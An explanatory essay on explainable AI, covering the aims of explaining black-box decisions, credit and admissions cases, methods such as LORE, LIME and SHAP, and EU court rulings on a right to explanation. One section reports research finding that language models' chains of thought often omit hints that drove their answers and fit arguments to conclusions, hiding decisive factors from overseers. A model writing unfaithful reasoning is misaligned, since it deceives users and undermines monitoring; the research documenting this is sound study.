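# Why open the black box? The aims of explaining AI decisions, and how they conflict

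## The list of aims and where it came from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that aims to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. It usually studies black boxes, which are decision systems whose inner workings are either secret or visible but not understandable to people. A typical example is a bank's credit model, which takes in facts about an applicant and returns a score. The applicant cannot find out the reason for the score, and very often the bank clerk cannot either.

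Giannotti (2023), in *The social dimensions of human-centered AI*, counts deep neural networks and ensembles (systems that combine the outputs of many models) as black boxes, and decision trees, linear models and rules as models that people can read. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, had already questioned this division, arguing that trees and rules are readable only while they stay small, and that a compact neural network may be easier to follow than a very deep tree.

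In June 2018, seven researchers in Pisa listed the benefits they expected from explaining black box decision systems. The short list ends *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018) and runs from helping a person whom a bank has refused to preserving human autonomy. Every item is a prediction about what will happen once explanations exist.

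### Two black boxes

Pedreschi and colleagues illustrate the danger with the three big American credit bureaus, Experian, TransUnion and Equifax. In the summer of 2002, a consumer group and a trade association compared the bureaus' scores for 502,623 people. For 29% of them, the highest and lowest scores differed by at least 50 points on a scale of about 400 to 800. The two groups calculated that a borrower wrongly scored below 620, the cutoff for ordinary mortgage rates, would pay about $124,000 more in interest over 30 years on a $150,000 loan.

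Pedreschi and colleagues conclude that the three scoring systems must have different hidden biases or be highly arbitrary. The original study, Consumer Federation of America's *Millions of Americans Jeopardized by Inaccurate Credit Scores* (2002), points instead to differences in the records the bureaus held. Of the 51 files the researchers checked closely, 78% lacked a revolving account in good standing, and 43% contained conflicting reports of how often the person had paid 30 days late. The study's sponsors conceded that 51 files are too few to generalise from. But if they are at all typical, even a perfect explanation of the scoring formulas would have missed much of the problem, because it lay in the data.

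St George's Hospital Medical School in London is an older and cleaner case. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, studied how he and his colleagues screened applications and wrote a program to do the same. By 1979 its gradings agreed with the selection panel's 90 to 95% of the time, and by 1982 it did all the initial screening. It inferred race from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, an applicant could lose 15 points for a non-European name, and women lost three points on average. In *A blot on the profession*, a medical journal editorial reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) estimated that up to 60 people a year may have lost an interview this way. They stressed that the program had copied the panel's bias and added no new bias.

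Many of the staff didn't know what the program contained, but its rules were clear enough once somebody looked. A neural network with millions of parameters is a different sort of black box, because it stays obscure even to an expert with full access.

### Kinds of explanation

In this field, an explanation is an account of why a system gave an output, in a form its intended reader can use. Pedreschi and colleagues distinguish two situations in which someone might have to produce one.

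In explanation by design, a developer builds a model together with an account of its logic. The developer has the training data and full control, and also uses the account to check the model before release. In after-the-fact explanation, an investigator reconstructs the logic of an existing model, often one that somebody else built. The investigator may see only inputs and outputs, and the task is even harder if the owner forbids test queries or the model uses facts about people that the investigator doesn't know of.

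Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision. In a toy example from Giannotti's slides, a system turns down a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and the explanation is a rule that the system refuses clerks aged 25 or under with incomes of 900 or less. The slides add a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the decision. In this case, that change is an income above 900. A global explanation covers the system's behaviour as a whole. The investigators at St George's needed one because they wanted to know how the program treated women and minorities in general, whereas a rejected applicant would more likely have asked for a local explanation.

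### The list of 2018

Two of the aims serve the individual. Explanation "may empower individuals" against automated decisions that harm them, exploit their weaknesses or violate their rights. It may also provide practical tools for the "right of explanation" that Pedreschi and colleagues find in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, provided the explanations are intuitive and usable for people with different levels of expertise.

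For companies, the hope is better procedures and standards for developing products that use machine learning, "thus increasing the trust of companies and consumers". For public bodies and citizens acting together, it is to discover new forms of discrimination against vulnerable groups and improve the rules against it.

The last two aims concern humanity at large. The argument is that people used to write algorithms and answer for their quality, but machines now learn algorithms from examples. Requiring these algorithms to be comprehensible is therefore a way to align them with human values and expectations, and to preserve "human autonomy and awareness in decision making". The four earlier aims are all qualified with the word "may", but these two are not, although they are the largest and the hardest to check.

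Pedreschi and colleagues test none of the six aims. The body of the paper proposes a method for merging many local rules into a global set, and its one experiment measures how well such a set imitates a model trained on data about more than 10,000 criminal defendants. Merging reduced the set from about 600 rules to about 50, with comparable fidelity, the share of cases in which the rules and the model give the same output. This is a useful technical result, but the experiment didn't involve anyone using the rules to dispute a decision, improve a product or find discrimination.

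The authors do see one practical obstacle. An outsider who wants to explain a company's black box needs records of its decisions, which the company holds. They suggest "watchdog platforms" where people would pool the decisions they have received. Without something like this, the aims that depend on outsiders can be met only if the company cooperates.

### How the wording changed

Six of the seven authors published a revised version the following year, *Meaningful Explanations of Black Box AI Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2019). It moves human values and autonomy from the last paragraph to the first, where it describes explainability as "dramatically urgent". The stated motive is still to empower people against harmful decisions, but the other three aims have become questions about whether explanations are useful for putting the legal right into practice, for industrial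 development, and for revealing new forms of discrimination. This position is more careful than the 2018 one, and better, because it treats usefulness as something to find out.

The European Research Council funded the project. KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti* gives the sum as 2.5 million euros over five years. The project began in September 2019 and ended in September 2025, a year later than planned. Giannotti's proposal, which appears in *Justifying AI decision making* on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, opens with the story of a wealthy friend who asks his bank for a credit card and gets a very low limit. The clerk cannot say why. The friend works his way up to the executives and learns, after a long investigation, that an algorithm had marked him down for the bad credit of his house's previous owner. Giannotti does not say whether the bank then raised the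 limit.

By February 2023, Giannotti's slides listed four aims for the project: to empower individuals against undesired effects of automated decisions, to implement the right of explanation, to help people make better decisions, and to "preserve (and expand)" human autonomy. Industrial standards and the discovery of discrimination were no longer on the list. The aim of helping people make better decisions was new, and it shifts attention from the person affected by a decision to the person who makes it with a machine's help, such as a doctor.

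The most important change was from increasing trust, an aim on the 2018 list, to calibrating it. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making*, says that AI can support human decisions only if users place "calibrated trust" in it, based on a grasp of what the system can and cannot do. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. The two aims can conflict, because an explanation that makes people comfortable with a bad model increases their trust in it when they should trust it less.

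The meaning of "by design" also narrowed. In 2018 and 2019 it covered any model, including a deep network, as long as an explanation came with it. The final report uses "interpretable-by-design" only for models that people can understand without any added component. The team writes that the project "concentrated on the algorithms for producing explanations", though it also tried explanations out on more than 200 health professionals and worked with lawyers on requirements under the EU's AI Act.

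### Two other lists

Lipton's list is two years older than the Pisa one. He collected the reasons researchers gave for wanting interpretable models and found five: trust, causality (clues about what causes what in the world), transferability (whether a model will hold up in new conditions), informativeness (giving a human decision-maker more than a bare answer), and fair and ethical decisions. In all five cases, he argued, developers train a model to score well on test data, while the people who deploy it also want something that nobody knows how to write as a formula. A hiring system, for example, should be lawful and ethical as well as accurate, so people ask to see how it works.

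His example for transferability shows a problem that looking inside a model can catch. A model that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk. They died less often in the data because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their risk.

Lipton was more sceptical than the Pisa group about trust. If trust means confidence that a model performs well, he argued, accuracy should be enough and interpretation "would serve no purpose". He also warned that developers who tune after-the-fact explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce plausible but misleading ones. He asked anyone offering such an explanation to set a clear objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. The 2018 list gives objectives but no evidence that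 explanations achieve them.

Five years on, the number of objectives had grown a good deal. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, went through more than 100 publications and extracted 29 things that people hoped explanation would bring. They assigned these to five groups, a division that *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) still uses for the AI Act:

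- users, such as doctors and loan officers, who want usable systems and trust that fits the system's quality;
- developers, who want to verify that a system works as intended and to improve its performance;
- affected parties, such as patients and loan applicants, who want fair and ethical treatment;
- deployers, such as a hospital manager who brings in a diagnosis system, who want staff to accept it and the law to permit it;
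- regulators, who want trustworthy systems and someone to hold accountable.

All six Pisa aims have some counterpart among the 29, but the groups show that the Pisa aims are ambiguous about who counts as a user. Pedreschi and colleagues write of "users subject to the decisions", whom Langer and colleagues would call affected parties. In the later scheme, autonomy belongs mainly to the user, who in a loan decision is the loan officer, not the applicant. An explanation that leaves the officer free to overrule the machine may do nothing for the applicant.

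Langer and colleagues also recorded which publications had tested their claims, and most had not. Nine publications claimed that explanation supports autonomy and 35 that it supports legal compliance, but none of them investigated those claims. Trust was the most frequently tested aim, yet more than sixty publications made claims about it without investigating them, and only two of the eleven that did investigate found clear support.

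### From explanation to result

Langer and colleagues model how explanation is supposed to work. A method produces information, the information helps a person understand the system, and that understanding affects whether the person gets what they wanted, with the context making each step easier or harder. They also make a distinction missing from the Pisa list, between wanting a system to be ethical and wanting to know whether it is. A regulator may want both. Explanation can provide the knowledge directly, but somebody has to act on it to make the system more ethical.

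So an aim is complete only when it specifies what someone explains, to whom, what that reader can then do, and what result should follow. Pedreschi and colleagues mostly name the result and leave the earlier steps unspecified. The six aims follow, with those steps filled in along the lines their paper suggests.

| Aim | What someone explains | To whom | What the reader can then do | Result that should follow |
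|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower individuals | One decision | The person it concerns | Change something, or dispute the decision | A better or corrected decision |
| Right of explanation | The logic behind an automated decision | The person it concerns | Make use of legal rights | A right that works in practice |
| Industrial standards | A model's behaviour and its faults | Developers and their customers | Repair the model, or decline to buy it | Safer products that merit trust |
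| Expose discrimination | The pattern of decisions across groups | Citizens, regulators, courts | Prove unequal treatment | Fairer decisions and better rules |
| Align with human values | What a system in fact responds to | Developers and auditors | Compare it with what people intended, and correct it | A system that does what people intended |
| Preserve autonomy | The grounds for an output | Whoever must decide or respond | Weigh the grounds against their own reasons | A choice that remains that person's own |

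The St George's case completed every step in its row. Two senior lecturers took the matter to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The program's written rules gave the commission concrete evidence, which a selection panel's private judgements would hardly have provided, and the commission had the legal power to act on it. Hansard's *st georges medical school* (1988) records a minister's answer that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had earlier rejected.

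The American borrowers of 2002 also received explanations, but these helped them much less. Nearly 70% of the 1,704 credit reports that the researchers examined gave the main reasons for the score as "serious delinquency, derogatory public record, or collection filed", or some combination of these. The reports did not identify the account responsible, and in many cases a reader could not tell which of the three problems applied. A borrower with an error on file therefore had no way of knowing which entry to dispute.

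## How explanations are produced and how to tell whether they are true

Each of the six chains begins with someone telling a reader why a system gave an output. If that explanation is false, the later steps can still happen, but the applicant changes something that didn't affect the output, and the auditor approves a model that treats people unequally. Readers can seldom check an explanation against the system's inner workings, because anyone who could follow those would hardly need the explanation. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly.

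Two standards for judging explanations are easy to confuse. Fidelity, which the Pisa group measured for its merged rules, is how often a simple model's outputs match those of the black box. Faithfulness is whether an explanation states what produced the output. Suppose someone had imitated the St George's program with a single rule about place of birth. The program also used surnames, but surname and place of birth are so often linked that the rule might have matched most of its gradings. The rule would then have had high fidelity, but it would still have misled an applicant born in London who lost points for a Pakistani surname.

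### A local surrogate, step by step

Many after-the-fact methods train a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box so that people can read it instead. A local surrogate only has to imitate the black box near one case. The Pisa group's own method is LORE (Local Rule-based Explanations), which Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. For the 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, it works like this:

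1. The investigator takes the clerk's record, x, and the black box's output for it, b(x), which is a refusal.
2. LORE generates neighbours, which are invented applicants who resemble the clerk. It starts from copies of the record, swaps values between them, changes some values at random, and keeps the best variants. It repeats this for ten generations.
3. LORE queries the black box to label every neighbour as a loan or a refusal.
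4. It fits a decision tree, c, to the labelled neighbours.
5. It follows the clerk's path through the tree. The path runs through "25 or under", "clerk" and "income of 900 or less" to a refusal, and these conditions are the explanation. Nearby branches that end in a loan supply the counterfactuals.

In step 2, "best" has an exact meaning. A variant z scores

fitness(z) = I(b(z) = b(x)) + (1 − d(x, z)) − I(z = x)

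where I is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not, and d is the distance between the two records on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula rewards variants that are close to the clerk and get the same output, and penalises exact copies. A second run rewards variants that get the opposite output. The two runs together yield about 1,000 neighbours, half of them on each side of the line between loan and refusal.

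The investigator can then check how well the tree c imitates the black box b on a set of cases Z:

fidelity = (number of cases z in Z for which c(z) = b(z)) ÷ (number of cases in Z)

Guidotti and colleagues report the F1 score, a measure closely related to this share that balances false alarms against misses. On a public set of German credit records, LORE's local trees averaged 0.988, while a single tree for all the test cases reached 0.571. The comparison is somewhat biased in LORE's favour, because the researchers scored each local tree on the same neighbours they had used to train it. A harder test is whether the tree gives the same output as the black box for the applicant whose decision it is meant to explain. On the German records it did so 92.5% of the time, and so failed for roughly one applicant in 13.

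The method assumes that a black box's decision boundary is simple close to any one case, however complicated it is overall. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that a model with complicated boundaries around every case has probably memorised its training data and isn't a good model anyway. This is plausible for most cases, but it doesn't guarantee a simple boundary around a particular applicant.

LORE also needs to query the black box freely. It runs ten generations of 1,000 candidates, so one explanation takes roughly 10,000 queries. Guidotti and colleagues think such access is realistic in a court case or inside a company, but a rejected applicant would not have it.

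### One applicant, three explanations

LORE had two well-known predecessors, both by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin. LIME (2016) generates neighbours at random and fits a weighted sum of features to them, giving closer neighbours more influence on the fit. Anchors (2018) builds a single rule, adding conditions until an estimated 95% or more of the neighbours that fit it get the same output.

Pedreschi and colleagues compare the three methods on one applicant from the German records, whom the black box had put in class 0, one of two credit classes. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues list all of LIME's weights in *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, the later journal version of the LORE paper.

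| Method | Explanation |
|---|---|
| LIME | For class 0: loan of 12 months or less (0.11), single man (0.07), credit history "critical account" (0.06). For class 1: current account holding 0 to 200 marks (0.09), instalments in the first income band (0.07) |
| Anchors | Credit history "critical account" and loan of 18 months or less, therefore class 0 |
| LORE | Amount above 836 marks, owns home, no other debtors and credit history "critical account", therefore class 0 |

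The weight of 0.11 means that if the loan had run longer, the prediction would on average have been 0.11 less in favour of class 0. Guidotti and colleagues reasonably find this harder to follow than a rule. But the weights show that some facts moved the prediction in the opposite direction, which neither rule shows.

All three methods pick out the credit history. LIME and Anchors also use the length of the loan, while LORE uses the amount instead. LORE's condition on the amount differs between papers. Pedreschi and colleagues print it as 836 or less, while both papers on LORE itself print it as more than 836. One version must be a misprint, but a reader could not tell which from the rule alone, and the two versions imply opposite advice on how much to borrow.

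LORE's surrogate matched the black box on the case being explained clearly more often than LIME's did in six of nine combinations of dataset and model. For a random forest (a large collection of decision trees) trained on data about criminal defendants, LORE matched 94% of the time and LIME 83%. LIME did better for a neural network trained on census data, matching 99.8% of the time compared with 91.8% for LORE.

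All three methods involve chance, so an applicant who asked for an explanation twice could easily get different reasons. Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE and Anchors ten times on each case and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, with 1 meaning the same features every time. LORE scored between 0.69 and 0.87. Anchors usually scored lower, with a low of 0.32 for one model of the German records.

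### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, divides a prediction among the input features. It borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its members. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the share of feature j as

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! ÷ m! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here m is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that leaves out j, and v(S) is the model's average output when only the features in S are known. The formula averages the change in v when j is added, over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

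Suppose a model predicts the risk that an applicant is refused from two features, age and income, and the average risk is 0.30. For one applicant, the predicted risk is 0.40 when only age is known, 0.50 when only income is known, and 0.80 when both are known. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, which averages to a share of 0.20. Income adds 0.20 or 0.40, which averages to a share of 0.30. The shares add up to 0.50, the gap between this applicant's risk and the average. SHAP guarantees that the shares add up to this gap, whereas LIME does not.

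Calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computing time. The German records have 20 features and therefore over a million possible sets of features, so the general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, uses a sample of those sets. The user must also decide how to average over the features that are "not known", and different choices give different shares.

### From local rules to a global account

To build a global explanation, Pedreschi and colleagues start from all the local rules and measure how much any two overlap in the records they apply to. They merge the two most similar rules into a more general one and repeat until only one rule is left. Then they choose the stage that best balances fidelity with a small number of rules.

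Their test, which cut about 600 rules to about 50, used data from COMPAS, a commercial score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The paper describes the fidelity as "comparable" but gives no figures. The black box was a random forest that the researchers had trained to reproduce COMPAS's risk categories, so the 50 rules approximate a model that itself only approximates COMPAS. The group's later GLocalX also uses merging, as do other methods such as *CFIRE* (2025), which looks for sets of features that repeatedly appear together in local explanations.

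The group's latest method, ILLUME, combines the local and global approaches in a different way. In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) train a neural network once to produce a separate grid of weights W(x) for each case. Multiplying the case's features by its grid gives a few new variables, which are the inputs to a single simple model used for all cases. If that model gives the new variable r a weight β_r, the importance of an original feature j for this case is Σ_r β_r W_jr(x). Each applicant therefore gets a local explanation based on the same global model.

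This saves a lot of time, because LIME and SHAP start afresh with each case and took over 20 seconds per explanation in a test with 32 features. ILLUME can also produce either weights or rules. When the simple model and the black box give different outputs for an applicant, ILLUME gives the applicant an explanation worked out for somebody else, the nearest case with the same black-box output on which the two match.

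Piaggesi and colleagues also ran one of the few tests that measure faithfulness directly. They built classifiers whose logic they knew, treated them as black boxes, and compared each explanation with that logic. A score of 1 means that the explanation weighted the features in the right proportions, and a score near 0 means that it was almost unrelated to the classifier's logic.

| | 4 features | 8 features | 16 features | 64 features, 48 of them irrelevant |
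|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILLUME | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| LIME | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| SHAP | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy of ILLUME's surrogate | 88% | 80% | 79% | 73% |

ILLUME scores highest throughout, but the decline from left to right matters more. With 64 features, its surrogate still predicted the right output 73% of the time, but its explanations bore almost no relation to the real logic, which checking only the outputs would not have revealed. SHAP's scores may be somewhat too low, since it measures contributions relative to an average case, which is not quite what the test measures. Still, real credit and medical records often have dozens of features, and for those nobody knows the correct explanation.

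Piaggesi and colleagues had no true explanations to compare against on real data, so they used substitute measures, which favoured different methods. LIME's explanations changed least between similar cases, scoring 0.98 for robustness against 0.37 for SHAP. SHAP's explanations followed differences in the black box's output most closely. Stability alone is little evidence that explanations are true, since a method that gave everyone the same explanation would be perfectly stable.

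### When methods disagree

People who use these tools often run into the problem. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

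The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top features in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP nearly agreed when they scored large patches of a picture (rank correlation 0.90), but two methods that score single pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001). When the researchers asked users how they settled such conflicts, 86% of the answers were either that they used a rule of thumb, such as choosing a favourite method, or that they didn't know.

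*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) helps explain this finding by pointing out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so that "it would be strange if they agreed". Disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same baseline and the same way of varying the input. The paper also cites a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can have all of three desirable properties: shares that add up to the prediction, consistent behaviour when models are added together, and a form of faithfulness. SHAP has the first two by design. The disagreement is therefore only partly a fault of the methods, but a loan applicant who receives one list of reasons does not know which quantity it represents.

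Even a single method's explanations can change for reasons that hardly affect the decision. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) replaced exact ages with age bands without changing the classifier. At most 5.8% of predictions changed, yet between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP values with no change in the predicted class. LIME's values changed less in relative terms, but they were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from one run to the next, so in four of six conditions the change was no bigger than LIME's own noise. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) applied SHAP to models that make the same predictions and found that different types of model get different explanations. Two models can reach the same answer in different ways, so SHAP isn't necessarily wrong there. But a bank that replaces one type of model with another may change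 the reasons it gives every customer without changing any decision.

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network, but some methods produce maps that barely depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. Maps that reflected the network's learning should have changed beyond recognition, and those from some methods did. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, because they mostly traced the edges in the picture. Binder, Weber and colleagues argued in 2023 that even a good map should change only partly when only the upper layers are random, because strong signals from the lower layers survive. The test is therefore better at identifying bad methods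 than at ranking decent ones.

All of these are honest failures, but developers can also make explanations mislead on purpose, as Popoola and Sheppard note.

### Language models' accounts of themselves

Many language models explain their answers in a chain of thought, text written before the answer that reads like a record of the model's reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines such text as faithful to the extent that its steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. Since researchers can't easily observe that reasoning inside the network, they look for behaviour that the text doesn't explain.

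One way to test whether a model's chain of thought is faithful is to alter it. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and inserted mistakes. If a model reaches the same answer despite a wrong step, it probably wasn't relying on that step. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports that models often get the right answer despite such errors. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* instead used ordinary questions, including pairs that can't both be answered yes without contradiction. A model that answers yes to both, with a different argument each time, is fitting its arguments to the answer. Models trained to reason at length did this less, but they were not entirely faithful either.

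The best-known test of whether a chain of thought is faithful comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked models each multiple-choice question twice, once plainly and once with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint was very probably the reason, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, and both did so less often on harder questions. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were on average longer than its faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

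Both models are now old, and newer research focuses on when models are faithful rather than whether they are. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure. An earlier comparison that it reviews found reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although it used only one kind of hint. As R1's 39% shows, a model can be more faithful than others and still not be very faithful. *Lie to Me* also separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether an overseer can learn what matters from the text. A model can write nothing false and still leave out the decisive factor, and how often this happens varies sharply between model families.

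There are also signs that a model's thinking is more faithful than the answer it shows the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines this gap in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The gap matters because the user often sees only the answer.

The main objection to the hint tests is that the hints are too easy to use. A model may need no reasoning to use a professor's opinion, so there may be none to write down. Von Arx and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in 2025 that when a hint takes real work to use, models nearly always write the work out. That is reassuring for complicated tasks, but what counts as complicated changes as models improve, so the result needs repeating with each generation. It is less reassuring for loan decisions, because the worrying influences, such as a foreign surname, need no working out.

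As Parcalabescu and Frank remarked in 2024, all these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other and do not examine its internal workings. An inconsistency is good evidence that an explanation is false, but passing the test is much weaker evidence that it is true.

### The case for models that need no explanation

Because of such problems, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that developers should make decisions about bail, credit or treatment with models that people can read in the first place. In her view, an after-the-fact explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be the same as the model, and nobody would need the model. If the explanation matches the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and that person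 has no way of knowing.

For records with a moderate number of meaningful features, the evidence mostly supports Rudin against the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Her example is a list of three rules that predicts rearrest from age, sex and number of previous offences about as well as COMPAS does. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, got about 67% accuracy from a simple formula with two features, age and previous convictions, against about 65% for COMPAS. In medicine, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) predicted deaths from pneumonia with a model that lets doctors see each component as a graph, and it did slightly better than a random forest. Its graphs showed the misleading effect of asthma that Lipton later cited.

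The reply is much stronger for images, speech and text. No one has written a readable set of rules that can translate a letter or hold a conversation, and the language models that can have billions of parameters. Rudin points to image classifiers that justify a label by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples. These are easier to follow, but they still use a neural network to determine which parts look alike, and a person can't read that step.

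Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) disagree with Rudin and want to "preserve the liberty of the data scientist" to use any model and explain it afterwards. They are right that outsiders need after-the-fact methods, because a journalist or regulator investigating a company's system has no say in how the company built it. The argument is weaker for the company itself. A lender that scores people on 20 columns of data can also build a readable model and measure how much accuracy it loses. If the loss is small, the lender has little reason to give applicants a reconstruction instead of the actual rule.

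## The legal right to an explanation of an automated decision

A lender in the European Union can mostly choose its own credit model, but the law limits its freedom to refuse credit without explaining why. The EU's highest court didn't settle whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains a right of explanation until February 2025. Lawyers were still arguing about this in 2018, when Pedreschi and colleagues assumed that the right existed and that only the practical tools to implement it were missing.

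The GDPR's rules on this subject bind the controller, the organisation that determines why and how to use someone's personal data:

- Article 22(1) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented.
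- Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, state their point of view and contest the decision.
- Under Articles 13 and 14, a controller must tell people, without waiting for a request, that it makes such decisions. It must also give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. Article 13 covers data that came from the person, and Article 14 covers data from elsewhere.
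- Under Article 15(1)(h), people can ask the controller for the same information themselves.
- Recital 71, in the preamble, repeats the safeguards and adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". One of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

### The dispute over recital 71

Only the recital mentions an explanation of a decision, and a recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no rights of its own. In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would nevertheless create a "right to explanation", which would let people ask why an algorithm made a decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right existed.

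Their argument depended on timing. A company can explain how its system works in general before it has decided anything, but it can explain a particular decision only afterwards. Article 13 applies when the company collects the data, so "the logic involved" there must mean how the system works in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and they concluded that it must have the same meaning. They also pointed out that explanation is not among the three safeguards listed in Article 22(3). The European Parliament had wanted explanation in the binding text, but the final version mentions it only in the preamble.

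This reading is careful about the wording, but it gives people a right to contest a decision but no right to know the reasons for it. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles objected later in 2017 that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights. A person can also make an Article 15 request after a refusal, when there is already a decision to explain.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017), by a team of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, examined whether AI systems could provide the explanations that the law already expects of people. The team thought this was generally feasible, though sometimes burdensome, and recommended holding AI to a similar standard for now.

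### SCHUFA and what counts as a decision

All of these rights apply only to solely automated decisions, and in lending it is often unclear who makes the decision. A credit agency calculates a score, and a bank then refuses the loan. SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. On that view, a refused applicant couldn't get an explanation from either of them, because the bank hadn't calculated the score and the agency hadn't made the decision.

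In December 2023, in Case C-634/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about the contract. The credit agency must then meet the GDPR's duties for automated decisions. The court also read Article 22(1) as a prohibition, so a company can break the rule even if the person concerned never objects.

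The ruling leaves lenders a way to avoid it, because a score might not count as a decision if a loan officer really does weigh it against other evidence. National courts have to work out case by case how much weight on the score is too much.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The case that settled the dispute over the right to an explanation began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman, known in court as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by a credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy.

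The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that the Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. It had already told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the court found this inadequate, and its ruling became final. But Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more since.

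CK went to court again, and the second court appointed an expert. The expert wanted the agency to hand over the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that the result could be checked, the agency would also have to list scores from the six months before and after, calculated by the same rule.

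There was good reason to check the agency's explanation. The information CK had received showed very good credit standing, but she had been refused because she was assessed as unable to afford 10 euros a month. So the explanation was either false or described a different calculation. The Austrian court asked the CJEU what CK could demand.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. Its main argument was that this information is meant to help people use their Article 22(3) rights, and they can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The court also compared translations of "meaningful information". The word used for "meaningful" means "useful" in Dutch, "relevant" in Romanian and "significant" in Spanish, and the court treated these meanings as complementary. Wachter,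 Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22(3) does not list an explanation, but the CJEU found the right in Article 15.

The controller must explain, briefly and in plain language, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, even if the system is complicated. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used.

The CJEU also ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because most people could not follow either. This stops a company from giving an applicant only mathematics they can't understand. But the ruling also gives CK little basis for demanding the formula, which the expert thought necessary for checking the agency's account.

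The CJEU suggested that CK could be told how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation for the 22-year-old clerk in Giannotti's slides. The agency could produce it by running its own model on changed data, without a surrogate. Such an answer would be true, but it could leave out a lot. CK might learn what income would have been enough without finding out that her address had counted against her.

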